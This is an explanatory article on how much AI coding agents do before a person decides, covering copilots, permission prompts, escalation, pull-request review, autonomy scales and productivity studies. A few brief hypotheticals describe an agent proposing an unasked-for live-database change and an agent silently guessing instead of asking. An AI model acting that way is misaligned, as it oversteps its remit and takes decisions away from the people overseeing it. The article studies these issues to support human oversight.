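# Delegation stages for AI agents: copilots, escalation on low confidence and human-approved pull requests

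## What an agent does and where a person can decide

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, for example by running code, editing files, searching the web or sending messages. A model without tools can only return text. Whoever deploys an agent must choose how much it does before a person decides something. Some systems propose a single line of code and wait for a keystroke, while others work unattended for most of an hour and return a finished change or a question. A decision point is a moment when the work stops, or when someone can stop it, so that a person can decide. The same choice arises when a customer-service agent is about to issue a refund, but software engineering offers the clearest cases because people use agents most there and programmers already had a routine for keeping a change separate until a colleague has looked at it.

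Code completion came first. In June 2021 the code-hosting site GitHub (2021) opened a technical preview of GitHub Copilot, which suggested whole lines or entire functions as a programmer typed. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition presented Devin, an agent with its own command line, code editor and browser. Wu (2024), in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, described it as able to complete tasks alone for an engineer to review. In May 2025 OpenAI and GitHub each introduced an agent that proposes pull requests, which are code changes kept separate from the main code until someone approves them. OpenAI's agent, announced in *Introducing Codex* (2025), works in an isolated cloud environment, and GitHub's starts work when a programmer assigns it a ticket. In 2026 vendors began to automate parts of the human role as well. In March Anthropic, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, announced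 a setting that lets the system make permission decisions previously made by the user. In September GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) gave administrators an option, off by default, to let Copilot approve pull requests.

### The working loop

In an invented example, a firm in London bills a customer in Auckland. Its system issues the invoice at 8 p.m. on 28 February, which is 9 a.m. on 1 March in Auckland. The software stores every time in coordinated universal time (UTC), which matches London time in winter, and the invoice page prints the stored value without converting it. The customer sees 28 February and complains, and somebody at the firm files a ticket reporting that the invoice page shows dates in the wrong time zone.

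An agent that receives this ticket works in a loop. The program around the model sends it the task and a list of the tools it may use. The model returns a tool call, which names a tool and gives its inputs, such as a code search for the word "invoice". The program carries out the call and sends back the result, which the model uses to choose the next call. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the program reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which the model directs the sequence of steps, from workflows, in which programmers set the sequence in advance.

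In its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic groups the steps into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and says that these phases blend and repeat. For the invoice, the agent might search for the code that prints dates, open the file, find the function that formats the stored time, and rewrite it to convert the time first. It would then add a test with an Auckland customer, run all the tests, read the one that fails, and edit again. A longer task can take dozens of such actions.

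The agent's sequence of steps isn't fixed in advance, so nobody can review it beforehand. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so if the agent settles early on the wrong function, its later edits and tests will target that function too. Planned decision points matter mostly for people who are not watching, since a person who is watching can step in at any time. In Claude Code, for example, the Escape key cancels the running tool call, while a typed correction waits until the current calls finish and reaches the model before its next step.

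### From ticket to release

Programmers seldom edit the main version of their code directly. In the workflow GitHub recommends, a programmer creates a branch, a line of work separate from the main code, and saves changes to it in small labelled steps called commits. The programmer then opens a pull request to merge the branch, with a summary and a link to the ticket. Automated tests and code analysis, also called continuous integration, run on the pull request. Reviewers comment on the whole change or on particular lines, the author adds commits in reply, and after approval somebody merges the change into the main code. Many teams also turn on branch protection, server settings that block a merge until the required approvals and checks are in place. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the pull request as both the main way to contribute code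 and the focal point for reviewing and discussing it.

Releasing code to customers is a separate step from merging it. Some teams release automatically within minutes of every merge, so approving the merge is in effect approving the release. Others collect a week or more of changes and test them together before releasing them.

If the change turns out to be bad, the team can revert it. GitHub's *Reverting a pull request* explains that this creates a new pull request to undo the old one, and somebody must merge the new one too. If later work has touched the same lines, the revert can conflict with it, and the team may have to revert individual commits instead.

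Agents fit into this path without changing it. The agent described in GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* works in its own temporary environment, where it can edit the code and run the tests. It puts its work on a branch and can open one pull request per task. GitHub warns that the agent receives the ticket's title, description and existing comments when somebody assigns it, but does not see comments that people add to the ticket afterwards. If an accountant writes under the invoice ticket the next morning that the monthly sales report must keep London dates, the agent will miss this unless someone repeats it in the pull request.

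### Five places to decide

*Accepting a suggestion.* The programmer does the work with help from a copilot, a system that proposes the next small step and leaves the person to decide whether to accept it. For example, when the programmer has found the faulty function and starts typing a conversion, the copilot shows the rest of the line in dimmed text. Microsoft's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code* describes the choices: Tab accepts the text, Escape dismisses it, and another key combination accepts only the next word. Each decision is small, and the programmer can see the surrounding code. But Microsoft notes that suggestions can repeat mistakes in that code. In a file where every other date is in UTC, a suggestion that wrongly prints UTC again would look correct because it matches the lines around it.

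*Allowing an action.* The agent now runs the loop, and the person receives permission prompts, each a request to allow one tool call before it runs. In the Manual mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In the invoice case, most prompts would be for routine actions, such as running the tests or editing the date function. But an agent that has misread the problem could propose to "correct" the dates in the live database by adding thirteen hours to each, and a person who reads that prompt can refuse it. A plan mode gives the person coarser control. The agent reads the code and writes out what it intends to do, and its edits normally wait until the user approves the plan.

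A person can decide by answering a question from the agent. The ticket reports that the time zone is wrong but doesn't specify the right one. The invoice arrived on 1 March for the customer, but the firm's own books record it in February. The code doesn't determine which date the page should show, so a well-behaved agent would hand the decision to a person, which is called escalation. Agents that work this way are often background agents, which take on a whole task without supervision and return a result or a question. Some systems tie escalation to confidence, an estimate of the probability that an output or action is right. This helps only if the estimates are well calibrated, meaning that outputs or actions rated 90 per cent likely to be right turn out right about nine times in ten.

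A rule triggers a permission prompt, but an agent asks a question only if it recognises that it has something to ask. An agent that guesses "customer's date" and carries on therefore takes the decision away from the person without anyone noticing. Settings can also affect how often an agent asks. Anthropic's auto mode encourages the model to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although the model still asks when the user's instructions depend on it doing so.

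*Approving the finished change.* The reviewer opens a pull request with a few edited lines, a new test and a row of passed checks. If all the older tests use London customers, the checks prove less than they seem to, because London time is the same as UTC in February. They also don't test whether this was the right thing to build. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* says that automated tests help to verify that code functions, but that human review remains crucial for whether it fits the wider system. Here, the monthly sales report calls the same date function, so the agent's fix moves the Auckland invoice from February's sales to March's. A reviewer who didn't know that the report uses this function would probably miss the problem and approve the change. GitHub also now lets administrators authorise Copilot to approve pull requests, so an approval no longer guarantees that a person read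 the change.

*Checking after release.* Once the new page is live, somebody watches the error logs, looks at a sample of invoices or waits for complaints. The first sign of a problem might be an accountant finding that the February invoice total has changed since last week. Nothing in the process forces this check, so it depends on someone having the job of doing it.

### What changes as the decision comes later

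| Decision point | What exists when the person decides | Undoing a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a suggestion | One proposed line on the screen | Delete the line |
| Allowing an action | The steps so far and one action waiting to run | Restore an edited file from a snapshot; a command on a live database may have no remedy |
| Answering the agent's question | Part of the change | Correct the answer and have the agent redo the work |
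| Approving the finished change | The whole change and its tests, on a branch | Revert through another pull request |
| Checking after release | A page that customers and accountants rely on | Revert, release again, and repair what the fault has already touched |

Further down the table, the person makes fewer but larger decisions. On the invoice task, a programmer might judge a dozen suggestions or answer eight permission prompts at the earlier stages, but would answer one question and read one pull request at the later ones. This is much of the later stages' appeal, because a user who must approve every file edit and command cannot start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic observed when it launched auto mode. The drawback is that more work gets built on a mistake before anybody sees it. A programmer who notices the wrong time zone while typing only has to change one line. By the time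 of the pull request, there are tests that expect the wrong time zone, and after release, an incorrect sales report may have reached the tax office, which reverting the code would not retract.

People have better information when they decide later. A user who is asked whether the agent may run the tests learns almost nothing about whether the fix is right, whereas a pull request shows the complete change and the test results. The risk does not rise steadily as the decision comes later, because what an action can affect matters as much as when a person sees it. A bad pull request does little harm while it stays on its branch. A single permitted command can do a lot of harm if it changes databases, deployments or other remote systems, which are not covered by the snapshots Claude Code takes before editing a file.

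### One product at several stages

A product's name does not reliably show what an agent does or where a person can decide. GitHub Copilot began as a copilot in the sense used here and still offers inline suggestions, which Microsoft's guide describes combining with chat and agents as the task changes. The same name also covers an agent that edits files in the programmer's editor and a cloud agent that opens pull requests. Within the editor, users choose among manual, assisted and allow-all permissions. Under the assisted setting, which GitHub (2026) made generally available in October, a language model evaluates each request to run a command, access a file path or open a web address. Requests it judges clearly safe go ahead, and the rest wait for the user.

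Claude Code has a similar range, and users can move along it mid-session with a keyboard shortcut. Recent versions start interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in the user's place, unless the account or its settings change that default. Organisations that use the configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, start in Manual by default. The underlying model can be identical in both cases, which fits the view in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability.

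One task can also pass through several stages. The programmer with the invoice ticket might ask the agent for a plan, remove the step that touches the database, let auto mode carry out the rest, and then send the pull request to a colleague who knows the sales report. To fix a misspelt heading on the same page, the programmer might just accept a suggestion.

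## How agent systems are ranked by autonomy

Since product names don't show how independently an agent works, researchers have tried sorting agents into levels. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They name each of their five levels after the role the user keeps. The user is whoever made the original request, usually a person but sometimes another AI agent.

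### Five roles for the user

| User's role | Who plans | What the user can change | When the agent stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user | Everything, since the user runs the whole job | After each piece of help; it acts only when the user calls on it or accepts a suggestion |
| 2. Collaborator | User and agent together | The plan and the agent's work, directly; the user can take over at any point | When it meets an obstacle or the user takes over |
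| 3. Consultant | The agent, after hearing the user's comments | The plan and the results, by asking the agent to revise them | When it needs the user's knowledge, preferences or login details |
| 4. Approver | The agent | Which actions need approval, before work starts; after that, yes or no | At a failure it cannot resolve, a missing password or a consequential action |
| 5. Observer | The agent | Nothing, apart from switching the agent off | When it finishes or someone switches it off |

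To illustrate the levels, Feng and colleagues use the same model, tools and request at each one. The request is to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. An operator decides to read some reports first and look for data later, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises pages when asked. A collaborator might give the reading to the agent and keep the data analysis. When the agent finds a paywalled article, it tells the collaborator, who decides whether to get the article or skip it.

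A consultant may have no way to take over the work, but can tell the agent to hold off on the data until the two of them have agreed on the research questions. The agent then rewrites its plan. An approver sees the plan only for information. The agent asks the approver for passwords when it reaches login screens and skips any other article it can't open. An observer only receives the finished report.

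The consultant and approver roles are the easiest to confuse, because the agent contacts the user in both. For example, before writing a report, an agent might ask a user acting as a consultant what they want from it. If the user is an approver, the agent has already chosen a casual document with bullet points and asks only for confirmation.

Feng and colleagues match the level to the work and don't treat a higher level as better. They recommend the operator level for high-stakes expert work and for people learning a skill, and the approver level for jobs with many low-stakes decisions. They see a case for the observer level mainly where human intervention would make the result worse or where the agent works in a closed environment, because small errors can compound over many steps when there is no user to step in.

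### Autonomy, capability and tools

Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's autonomy from its capability, which is how well it performs its tasks, though people often confuse the two. They also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, the capacity to act on an intention, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision. An agent with a browser and a command line has far more agency, but it has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

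Because of this separation, people deploying agents can adopt a stronger model without removing a decision point. The separation is incomplete, though, because a weak agent left to run unattended will only be useful on simple, well-defined tasks. The consultant and approver levels also require the agent to recognise which questions to ask and which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues list both as open problems.

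### Where copilots and pull-request agents fall

A copilot belongs at the operator level, which Feng and colleagues say the copilot metaphor fits. An agent that escalates can belong at the consultant or approver level, depending on what it asks for. The programmer is a consultant if the agent with the invoice ticket asks which date the page should show, and an approver if the agent has already chosen the customer's date and asks for permission to continue.

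Pull-request agents are harder to place. In a table of example systems as of June 2025, Feng and colleagues put GitHub Copilot Agent at the consultant level and Devin at the approver level. Yet Devin and GitHub's cloud agent both do a task alone and then give an engineer finished work to review.

The programmer's role also changes as the work proceeds. Between receiving the ticket and opening the pull request, the agent may ask nothing, which makes the programmer an observer. Once the pull request is open, the programmer can ask for revisions as a consultant or edit the branch directly as a collaborator. Somebody then has to approve the merge, so even an agent that asked no questions while working can't release anything alone.

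The person who approves a merge is often a colleague who never instructed the agent, and a scheme based on the user's role does not account for that colleague. The server's branch protection, which is also outside the agent, blocks unapproved merges. If an administrator turns it off and gives the agent permission to merge, the agent can change the main code on its own, even though its model and instructions are the same.

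### Testing and certifying a level

Feng and colleagues propose a test called an assisted evaluation, which measures the least user involvement an agent needs to reach a pass mark on a set of tasks. The agent first works alone and counts as level 5 if it passes. Otherwise, a standby user, who can be a person or another AI agent, starts approving and rejecting its actions. If that isn't enough, the user also gives feedback and preferences, and becomes more involved in each round until the agent passes. The user records every intervention, and the evaluator assigns a level from the record. This can take five rounds, so an evaluator may prefer to start at the level they expect and move up or down.

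An agent's level depends heavily on the pass mark. Suppose an agent completes 70 per cent of the tasks alone, 85 per cent with approvals and rejections, and 95 per cent with fuller feedback. It rates as level 5 if the pass mark is 60 per cent, level 4 if it is 80 and level 3 if it is 90. Harder tasks would also lower its level. The rating therefore depends on capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to measure separately.

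The test can also make an incompetent agent look cautious. An agent that guesses the wrong date for the invoice page and carries on will fail alone, then pass once a user's feedback corrects it. It gets a lower level than an agent that guesses correctly, although neither would ask anyone for help in normal use.

The test doesn't measure whether the user reviews an agent's requests before approving them. An agent built to wait for permission would stall when working alone and fail the first round, but with a standby user who approves everything, it could pass and receive level 4. It would take the same actions as an agent that never asked, only more slowly. Feng and colleagues make a related point about company safety frameworks that use autonomous task completion as a risk threshold. They argue that if an agent can't earn revenue alone but can do so after one simple approval, its risk is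 similar to that of an agent that needs no approval. They also ask how designers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping". An evaluator could measure it by adding some harmful proposals to the tasks and recording how many the user refuses.

The same difficulty affects their proposed autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would give a third party, such as the UK AI Security Institute, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The third party would run private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or a better case. Other developers and agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata, which could help them choose agents that work well together. For example,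 a team of only operator-level agents would wait for someone to assign it work.

Autonomy certificates would work best for agents with a fixed configuration, because a change such as adding a tool that can modify a database would require renewal. A minor update might go through faster. Claude Code has several permission modes, and its certificate would have to reflect the most permissive one, so readers would learn little from it about how a cautious team uses the agent. A certificate also couldn't stop an approver from agreeing to everything. A third party could reasonably certify the narrower claim that the agent stops before certain actions.

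### Scales built on other criteria

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remotely controlled undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described ten levels of automation, each dividing decisions differently between a person and a computer. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, then narrows them down, then recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its choice if the person approves, at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects in time, and at level 7 it acts and then reports. At levels 8 and 9 it tells the person progressively less, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

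The step from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens to a pull request when a busy reviewer doesn't respond. A system that waits for approval leaves the agent's change unmerged, whereas one that merges after 24 hours unless somebody objects releases it. Feng and colleagues' five roles have no obvious place for a veto with a deadline, but *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) includes a scale by Simmler and Frischknecht that distinguishes a human who approves an action from one who merely doesn't veto it.

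The driving levels published by SAE International, an engineering standards body, run from 0 to 5 and depend partly on where the system works. At levels 1 and 2, the car assists a human driver. At level 3, it drives itself, but a person must take over if it can't continue. At level 4, the system handles those situations itself within a limited environment, and level 5 removes that limit. A coding agent that may merge changes on its own, but only to a project's documentation, would resemble level 4.

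The comparison with driving fails at the fallback, when the system hands control to a person. A driver must take over a car within seconds, whereas a coding agent can leave a question open overnight with little harm beyond the delay. Driving also has no equivalent of the pull request, which lets a person review finished work before it takes effect.

Cihon and colleagues tried to judge autonomy from an application's source code, without running it. They used AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, in which developers express many of the relevant choices as settings. One setting determines whether an agent seeks human input after every step, only about when to stop, or never. The researchers rated autonomy as lower, middle or higher on five attributes:

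- the actions the system can take
- the environment it runs in
- how its agents interact
- how it involves people
- how well people can see what it is doing

Three researchers rated ten applications this way. Eight applications received the highest rating for actions. Seven received the highest rating for human involvement, meaning that their agents never consulted the user. The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For actions, kappa was only 0.30. Cihon and colleagues point out that actions are harder to assess because developers can add their own tools or use other frameworks.

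Reading code costs little and avoids the risk of an agent doing damage during a test, but a single rating can hide how an application involves people. Cihon and colleagues say that two of the ten applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each have one sub-agent that requires a person and others that don't. Yet they rate GraphRAG at the lowest level of autonomy for human involvement and Dream Team at the highest. They also ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click, and suggest that the answer may depend on the actions involved. Branch protection doesn't appear in a pull-request agent's code, so an inspector might find that the agent never consults anyone and miss the reviewer who can stop its work.

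### The share of work that AI leads

A company can also measure how much of its work AI does. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced such a figure for the company's own AI research and development. The rating scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which borrows its name from a database of American jobs and the tasks they involve. Epoch AI, a research organisation, listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far current AI automates each one:

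| Rating | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Marginal: occasionally convenient, for example for looking things up |
| 2 | Assists: speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
| 4 | Leads: completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
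| 5 | Autonomous: completes the task with little or no human involvement |

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic applied the scale. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest. Claude investigated how people did these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

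Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the starting point as 1 per cent in March instead. More than 90 per cent of the work was at "collaborates" or above, and none was fully autonomous.

A person still supervises, corrects and approves the work when Claude leads a task, so an agent could lead a task even if a programmer reviews every pull request it opens. The rating also combines two roles that Feng and colleagues would separate: a consultant, who guides the work, and an approver, who accepts or rejects it. The share of work that Claude leads can rise without anyone removing a point where a person decides.

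Epoch AI called its ratings "quite subjective", and in Anthropic's version a Claude model judges how much of the work Claude did. Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, states that an outside check would need a common method and a test of the judging model, either by a third party or with another company's model. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data to monitor such figures.

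### Products, tasks and actions

A product with adjustable settings has at best a range of levels. A task is a better unit because it has particular settings and particular people around it, but even one task can involve several roles. With one plausible set of permissions, the invoice ticket might look like this:

| Action | What a person decides | Closest role |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the date function on a branch | Nothing at the time | Observer |
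| Choosing which date the page should show | The answer to the agent's question | Consultant |
| Running a command on the live database | Whether the agent may run it | Approver |
| Merging the change | Whether to accept the whole change | Approver, but often a colleague instead of the user |

It is therefore most accurate to assign an autonomy level to a type of action under particular settings and permissions. A team that wants one level for the whole task should use the level of the least supervised action that could do lasting harm. An average would be misleading, because fifty supervised file edits don't make one unsupervised command on a live database any safer.

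Rating each action separately still misses the actions' combined effect. Each edit to the date function may be harmless on its own branch, but together the edits move an invoice from February's sales report to March's. A person can only judge that by looking at the whole change, so approving each edit can't replace reviewing the pull request.

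## Copilots and the acceptance of each suggestion

Copilots belong at Feng and colleagues' operator level. Code completion is the best-studied example, partly because editors can log every suggestion and every keystroke that accepts one.

### From keystroke to suggestion

When a programmer types or pauses, the editor can send the model a description of the code and its recent changes. In the system Microsoft describes in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), the description includes the current file with numbered lines, extracts from recently viewed files, a record of recent edits, and the line with the cursor. The recent edits help because they hint at what the programmer is in the middle of changing.

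More than 70 per cent of the opportunities for a suggestion call for a completion, which continues the text at the cursor. The model can also rewrite nearby lines or propose a change further away, even in another file. GitHub Copilot previously used a separate model for each of these and always tried completion first, so it could extend a programmer's mistake. In one of Microsoft's examples, a programmer writing code for feeding fish to penguins types "Fa" at the start of a new name. The older system completes it as "FastingPenguin", while the new model corrects it to "Fish".

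The new model can return several edits at once. The editor shows the first and stores the rest, so the next appears as soon as the programmer accepts the previous one. Suppose the programmer with the invoice ticket gives the date function a new input, the customer's time zone. Copilot could then offer to add that input everywhere the function is called, one Tab press at a time. One of those calls is in the monthly sales report, which has to keep London dates. A programmer who keeps pressing Tab without checking each edit would fix the invoice page but break the report within seconds.

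A correct suggestion can still be unwelcome, because reading it interrupts the programmer. Microsoft therefore trained the model to sometimes return nothing, and found that models did better with users when the training data favored making no suggestion in doubtful cases. Another approach is to predict whether the programmer will accept a suggestion. A company studied in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) does this with a tool called Circuit Breaker, which uses simple numbers such as how many lines of code precede the suggestion.

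The programmer can accept a suggestion, accept it and then edit it, dismiss it, or keep typing. Acceptance rates from different studies aren't strictly comparable because researchers count these responses differently. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) divides acceptances by all suggestions shown, including those the programmer typed past. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) divides them by acceptances plus rejections.

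### When suggestions save time

An accepted suggestion saves typing and thinking, but every suggestion takes time to read, including the ones the programmer rejects. If a programmer accepts a share *a* of suggestions, saves *s* seconds on each accepted one and spends *r* seconds reading each suggestion, the average time saved per suggestion is *a* × *s* − *r* seconds. The copilot therefore saves time only when *a* is greater than *r* ÷ *s*.

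Take 100 suggestions that need 5 seconds' reading each, with 20 seconds saved per acceptance. Reading costs 500 seconds, so the programmer has to accept 25 suggestions to break even. All the figures in this table are invented, and show what happens when the assumptions change:

| Accepted out of 100 | Reading and errors | Time saved | Time spent | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Reads each for 5 seconds | 500 s | 500 s | 0 |
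| 33 | Reads each for 5 seconds | 660 s | 500 s | 160 s |
| 25 | Dismisses 50 at a glance (0.3 seconds each), reads the rest for 5 seconds | 500 s | 265 s | 235 s |
| 25 | Reads each for 2 seconds | 500 s | 200 s | 300 s |
| 40 | Reads each for 5 seconds, but accepts one bug that takes 10 minutes to fix | 800 s | 1,100 s | −300 s |

Real acceptance rates are close to the break-even point in this example. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports field experiments in which developers at Microsoft accepted about 25 per cent of GitHub Copilot's suggestions. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites a rate of around a third at the company ZoomInfo. Copilots may still save more time than these rates imply, because programmers don't read every suggestion for five seconds.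 *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* treats any rejection within 0.3 seconds as blind, meaning that the programmer didn't consider the suggestion.

Programmers also have an incentive to skim. A programmer who reads each suggestion for two seconds gains five minutes over 100 suggestions, but a single bug that takes ten minutes to fix uses up twice that. The programmer gains the time immediately, while the bug may not appear for weeks, so they get little warning that they are reading too fast.

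Office copilots usually involve fewer and larger decisions. With Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works in programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, a worker might ask for a draft email or a meeting summary. The worker has few unwanted suggestions to read, but each result takes longer to check. A programmer can test a suggested line of code by running it, whereas someone who missed a meeting can check the summary only by reading the transcript or asking a colleague who attended. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) covers large firms that gave licences to randomly chosen workers for at least six months. On average, 38 per cent of those workers used Copilot in a given week, most often in Teams. This figure doesn't show how many drafts the workers kept or corrected.

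### What the trials found

The best-known estimate of a copilot's benefit dates from 2022 and is now mostly of historical interest. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues recruited 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server and gave 45 of them GitHub Copilot. Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a reduction of 55.8 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 21 to 89). The task was small and self-contained, participants earned more for working faster, and a program counted as finished once it passed twelve automated tests. Peng and colleagues, some of whom worked for GitHub or Microsoft, did not examine the quality of the code. Later studies of broader groups have all found smaller gains, according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026). One of them was a randomised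 trial at Google, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), which found that developers with AI were about 21 per cent faster.

Cui and colleagues studied 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. In experiments that ran between September 2022 and December 2023, the companies gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot before their colleagues. Those who took it up completed 26 per cent more pull requests a week. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 46 per cent. The evidence on quality was mixed. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests, but at Accenture the share of builds that succeeded fell by about 17 per cent. Copilot was then essentially a completion tool, so these experiments are the most direct evidence on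 accepting suggestions, although the models it used are now several generations old.

A trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had a very different result. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 developers through 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a random draw determined whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. They mainly used Cursor, a code editor that offers chat and agents as well as completion, so the trial tested more than the acceptance of suggestions.

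The slowdown may not apply to current tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) reports on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

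METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of the developers surveyed, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which are likely to be the tasks where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

In November METR piloted a design in which everybody works on the same task with AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because nobody worked without AI, the pilot can't be used to update the 19 per cent figure, but it suggests that a productivity estimate tied to one model goes out of date quickly.

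### What an acceptance establishes

An acceptance shows that the programmer took the text, but not that they checked it. Some programmers accept first and think later. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), a study of programmers using Copilot, calls this "deferring thought" and accounts for it when estimating how long they spend checking suggestions. Microsoft also records how many accepted characters remain after 30 seconds and after five minutes. This measure excludes text that the programmer deletes straight away, but a wrong date in a monthly sales report would easily go unnoticed for five minutes.

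How people respond also depends on how the editor presents suggestions. Microsoft cut dismissals per user by 22 per cent without changing the model, by stopping ignored suggestions from reappearing. A high acceptance rate also does not identify the programmers who use a copilot best. In Cui and colleagues' data, Microsoft developers who had been less productive before the experiment accepted 25.9 per cent of suggestions, while the more productive accepted 24.2 per cent. The less productive developers may have had more to gain from the suggestions, or may have checked them less. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* cites evidence that acceptance rates correlate with how productive programmers feel, but the developers in METR's first trial felt faster with AI even though they worked more slowly.

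Surveys suggest that many people accept code they haven't read closely. Of the 116 respondents to *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25 per cent said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and all but one had at some point accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Careful readers were much less likely to accept code because it "looks right" (a correlation of −0.68) and reported fewer bugs in what they accepted (−0.53). These findings are self-reported, so they can't prove that careless reading caused the bugs, though it is the obvious explanation.

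Other programmers describe themselves as more careful. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 89.8 per cent of respondents said they always or often verify AI-generated code. Both surveys could be right, because a person can verify code by running it or looking it over without reading every line. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) found that programmers often treated suggestions as drafts and kept changing them, and that they were more likely to accept suggestions on tasks they considered either very familiar or very unfamiliar. Quick acceptances deserve less trust on unfamiliar tasks, because programmers are less likely to spot a mistake at a glance than they are on familiar ones.

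A coding assistant can highlight the doubtful parts of a suggestion, using the probability the model gave each token (a word or part of a word). *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites a study in which such highlighting did not change programmers' behaviour. These probabilities are also a poor guide to errors. A harmless variable name can have a low probability because many other names would have worked, and a wrong time zone can have a high one because the rest of the file uses it. In experiments with other decision aids, people relied less on bad advice when they had to work on the problem before seeing the AI's answer. But this takes effort and would remove most of the benefit of code completion.

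### What copilots still suit

Agents now produce far more code than completion alone. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub users to compare developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Completion raised commits by 36 per cent. The increase reached about 140 per cent when developers added agents that work alongside them, and 180 per cent when they also used agents that work alone. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found smaller increases across 718 firms, but again a larger one for agents. Pull requests rose by 23 per cent after firms adopted agents and by a statistically insignificant 5 per cent after they adopted coding assistants.

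Code completion speeds up only the writing of code. Demirer and colleagues estimate that it increased lines of code by 228 per cent but releases by 10 per cent, because people still had to integrate the code, review it and decide what to release. A team that wants more finished software therefore has little reason to choose a copilot over an agent for routine, well-specified work.

A copilot still makes sense for an edit that is quicker to make than to describe, such as correcting a misspelt heading. It also suits work where programmers find out what they want as they write, and it suits learners if they stop to understand what they accept. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, 93.1 per cent of respondents said AI had solved a problem for them that they then did not understand, and 87.1 per cent preferred a "Do It With Me" approach to full automation. Several programmers interviewed for *Technical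 Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* delegated the coding but kept control of business logic or major decisions. These preferences don't prove that working this way gives better results.

The stronger argument for keeping a person in charge of planning is that some requirements aren't in the code or the ticket. For example, the accountants need London dates, but there is no sign of this in the date function. A programmer who checks the places that call the function might notice the sales report and remember this, whereas an agent working alone would have to ask.

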